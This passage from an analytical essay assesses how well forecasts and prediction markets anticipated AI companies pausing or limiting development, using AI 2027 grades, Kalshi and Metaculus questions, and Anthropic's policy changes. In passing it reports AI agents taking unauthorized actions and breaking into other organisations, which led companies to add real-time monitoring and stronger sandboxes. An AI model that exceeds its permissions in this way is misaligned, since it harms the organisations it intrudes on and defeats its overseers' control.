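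In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote of the race, "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain." Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. This error matters for forecasting restraint, because a company that is nine months ahead can pause for six weeks and keep most of its lead. One reader objected that the grading didn't name the company in front. The group had already published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain.

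Other predictions about conduct are harder to grade:

- The scenario has the US Department of Defense "quietly but significantly" increasing its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. The department did sign with OpenAI, but in February and during a very public quarrel with Anthropic.
- OpenBrain's security in early 2026 protects it "only against low-priority attacks from capable cyber groups". Outsiders can't check this for a real company.
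- In early 2027, OpenBrain keeps a model called Agent-2 from the public, officially because of its dangers but really to concentrate on using it for AI research. Anthropic likewise held back Mythos in April 2026, partly because it considered the model too dangerous to release, as Fortune (2026) reported. The scenario was roughly right about the act, but we can't tell whether it was right about the motive.

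*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading developer eventually slows down and one in which it doesn't. There were good reasons to write both, but only one can turn out to be right about whether the developer slows down.

The best-known grade, that progress reached about 65% of the predicted pace, covers things like test scores, computing power and revenue rather than restraint. The figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. AI Futures Project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

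### What the forecasting platforms expected

In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked volunteer forecasters on Metaculus, a site without betting, whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (Metaculus, 2024) had a later deadline and a condition that was harder to meet. According to Manifold's copy of the question, one of the three had to announce a pause, of any length, of "all training runs above a certain size, citing safety reasons".

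A contract on the exchange Kalshi had a much easier condition to satisfy. It requires only that one of four developers has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The price was 13% in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* and 10% in ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, both from early June 2026. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, a play-money market, also counted a delayed product as a pause or limit.

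Two more Metaculus questions were about promises to limit AI. *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) was about a shared commitment by the labs to constrain their AI's capabilities. *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* covered "specific limitations" on how autonomous a company's systems may be.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
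| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause of all large training runs before 2026 | 4% in January 2025, later 2.5%, then 0.1% in the autumn | No such announcement is known |
| Joint commitment by three developers before 2026 | 10% | No new joint statement is known |
| Kalshi: any pause for safety before 2027 | 10% to 13% in June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed pauses in August |
| Manifold: large company pauses or limits development before 2027 | 25% in May 2026 | Meta's and Anthropic's delays seem to qualify |
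| Chief executive commits to limits on autonomy before 2027 | 22% in autumn 2025, 10% in July 2026 | Still open |

Forecasters scored very well as long as no company paused. A forecast of 2.5% for an event that doesn't occur scores 0.0006, close to a perfect 0. But until August 2026, anyone who always said that no company would pause would have scored even better without understanding anything about the companies. If the August pauses count, as the contract's wording suggests, the Kalshi price of 10% scores 0.81.

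That single bad score doesn't show that the price was unreasonable in June. The price also hardly reflected the considered judgment of many people, since only about $5,000 had been traded in total, and $4 in the latest day, according to ClearMarket.

The wording of the questions matters as much as the forecasts. Anthropic's postponement of a single run meets Kalshi's criteria, but would probably have failed the earlier Metaculus test, because Anthropic didn't say that it had stopped all runs above a certain size. The question about autonomy may be disputed in January. A lenient judge could count Altman's call for limits on superintelligence, or OpenAI's pause of tool use, as a commitment to specific limitations, while a strict judge would say that Altman proposed a rule for everyone and that OpenAI's pause was temporary.

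### Commentary of early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and many observers concluded that voluntary pauses were over. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested it was "impossible for any one AI company to slow development without regulatory input". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reported that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

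Taken literally, the statement that no company could slow down alone proved wrong within months. The expectation Mowshowitz reported is harder to judge. Amodei spoke of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but six weeks may not "much interfere" with the plans of a company that kept updating its best models. Both sides can claim to have been right, as usually happens when a prediction doesn't include a number.

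Anthropic's own expectations were no more accurate. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had earlier argued that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. After the summer's incidents, it paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes meant to contain its models.

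### Few companies, and the same shocks

At least six developers have written passages about competitors into their safety frameworks, and none is known to have used one to relax a safeguard. It is tempting to conclude that companies don't use them. But if each company had a 39% chance of doing so, independently of the others, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the six did:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

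If none of six companies has taken a particular action, the underlying rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 5%, we would need 59 companies, none of which had taken it. Forecasters can instead ask about decisions each company makes often, such as whether it publishes a system card on the day it releases a model. This gives dozens of observations a year, though several decisions by the same company tell us less than the same number by different companies.

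The six companies' decisions are not independent either. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared Anthropic's August pause with OpenAI's. Both pauses followed the discovery that the companies' agents had broken into other organisations, so counting them as two separate cases of restraint would exaggerate the evidence. If the correlation between companies' decisions is 0.5, six companies provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones.

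It helps to forecast the shock and the response separately. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another serious incident in 2027, and a given company has a 40% chance of pausing for a month if one happens and a 10% chance if not. Its overall chance of pausing is then 25%. If an incident happens, the forecaster can check whether the 40% was reasonable separately from her estimate of how likely an incident was. Differences in how companies respond to the same kind of shock, such as those between OpenAI and Google in 2026, are also useful for forecasting.

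### Rules that change and facts that arrive late

Forecasters learn from repeated behavior, but developers often change their rules before a behavior can repeat. Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anyone who had studied how the company applied its old promise to pause would have had to start again in February. Capabilities change the situation just as quickly. In about two months, Anthropic went from holding back all Mythos-class models to selling one, so a forecast based on its caution in April would have failed in June.

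This is less of a problem for shorter forecasts. In a question about the next three months, forecasters can specify which version of the policy applies, and they can ask separately whether the company will replace it. But a three-month forecast is of little use to a legislator drafting a law that will take two years to pass.

Facts also come out late. Gemini's break-ins in May became public only in September, so a forecasting question that closed in August would have been resolved as if they hadn't happened. Axios learned of Anthropic's summer pauses only when the company described them afterwards. The size of training runs may never become public. AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5 by early 2026, but called its uncertainty "extremely wide".

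The fine print above gives the judges three months after the deadline for this reason. Forecasters should also treat a "no" as meaning that nobody found out. If companies pause in 30% of years but keep 40% of those pauses secret, outsiders will see a rate of only 18%. Waiting longer before judging reduces this error, but it delays the score and doesn't help with pauses that never become public.

### Companies that read the forecasts, and researchers who need the companies

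An AI company, unlike a hurricane, may respond to a forecast about it. David Sacks's dare, for example, gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to slow down to prove him wrong. *AI 2027* has the same difficulty because it aims both to be accurate and to start a conversation about steering towards a better future. If a developer read the scenario and became more careful, the forecast would look worse because the warning had worked.

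A company can also determine the outcome of a forecast about itself. Kalshi bars the developers' employees and anyone else with inside information from trading on its pause contract, according to Solflare. This limits insiders' profits, but it can't stop a company from timing an announcement for other reasons. Researchers can seal some forecasts until the deadline so companies can't react to them. They can also favour conduct that is hard to change, such as moving hundreds of engineers, over statements, which take little effort to produce.

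The people who know the companies best often depend on them. METR needs the consent of OpenAI and Anthropic to see inside them, and a researcher who publicly predicts that a company will break a promise may worry about losing access. Money and jobs create similar problems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and disclosed that some of the experts listed as authors may hold positions in organisations with an interest in AI. They collected the answers anonymously and reported only combined results, and the core team declared no competing interests.

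Anonymity makes it easier for experts to be frank, but readers can't tell from combined results whether experts with ties to developers answered differently. Saeri and colleagues could publish separate averages for experts with and without such ties, as long as both groups are large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Before accepting access, evaluators can also ask for the right to publish.

In the same survey, experts gave, on average, a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within about five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The estimate does not predict how developers will behave, although it can look as if it does, and nobody can test it against what a company does next year.

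### More and less predictable conduct

Developers' routine actions are the easiest to predict. A company that makes eight releases a year on random days has an 86% chance of making at least one in any three months, and we can calculate this without a theory of its motives. Developers also tend to publish documents that have a deadline, as they did with most of the frameworks promised at Seoul, but the quality of such documents is harder to predict.

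Goals that a company sets for itself may also be fairly predictable. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Its target date was 1 January 2027, stated with "moderate confidence", and it finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The roadmap could supply many forecasting questions, but Anthropic chooses the goals, can change them and reports on its own success. Anyone who uses the roadmap for a base rate should save each goal on the day it appears and count any goal that Anthropic later weakens as a miss.

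Revenue and test scores lie somewhere in between. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend and check the result against a number, but they can still be wrong. In the survey that AI Futures Project cites, forecasters expected AI models to reach 88% on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a whole against changing their views much in response to having overestimated progress.

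Voluntary slowdowns have no such trend. A forecaster can say with some confidence that a developer is more likely to pause just after a serious incident of its own than in a quiet month. It is much harder to predict when the pause will come, how long it will last and whether rivals will follow, because each depends on private estimates of danger and on plans that outsiders don't see. The length of safety tests is even harder to predict, since a forecaster may never learn whether she was right.
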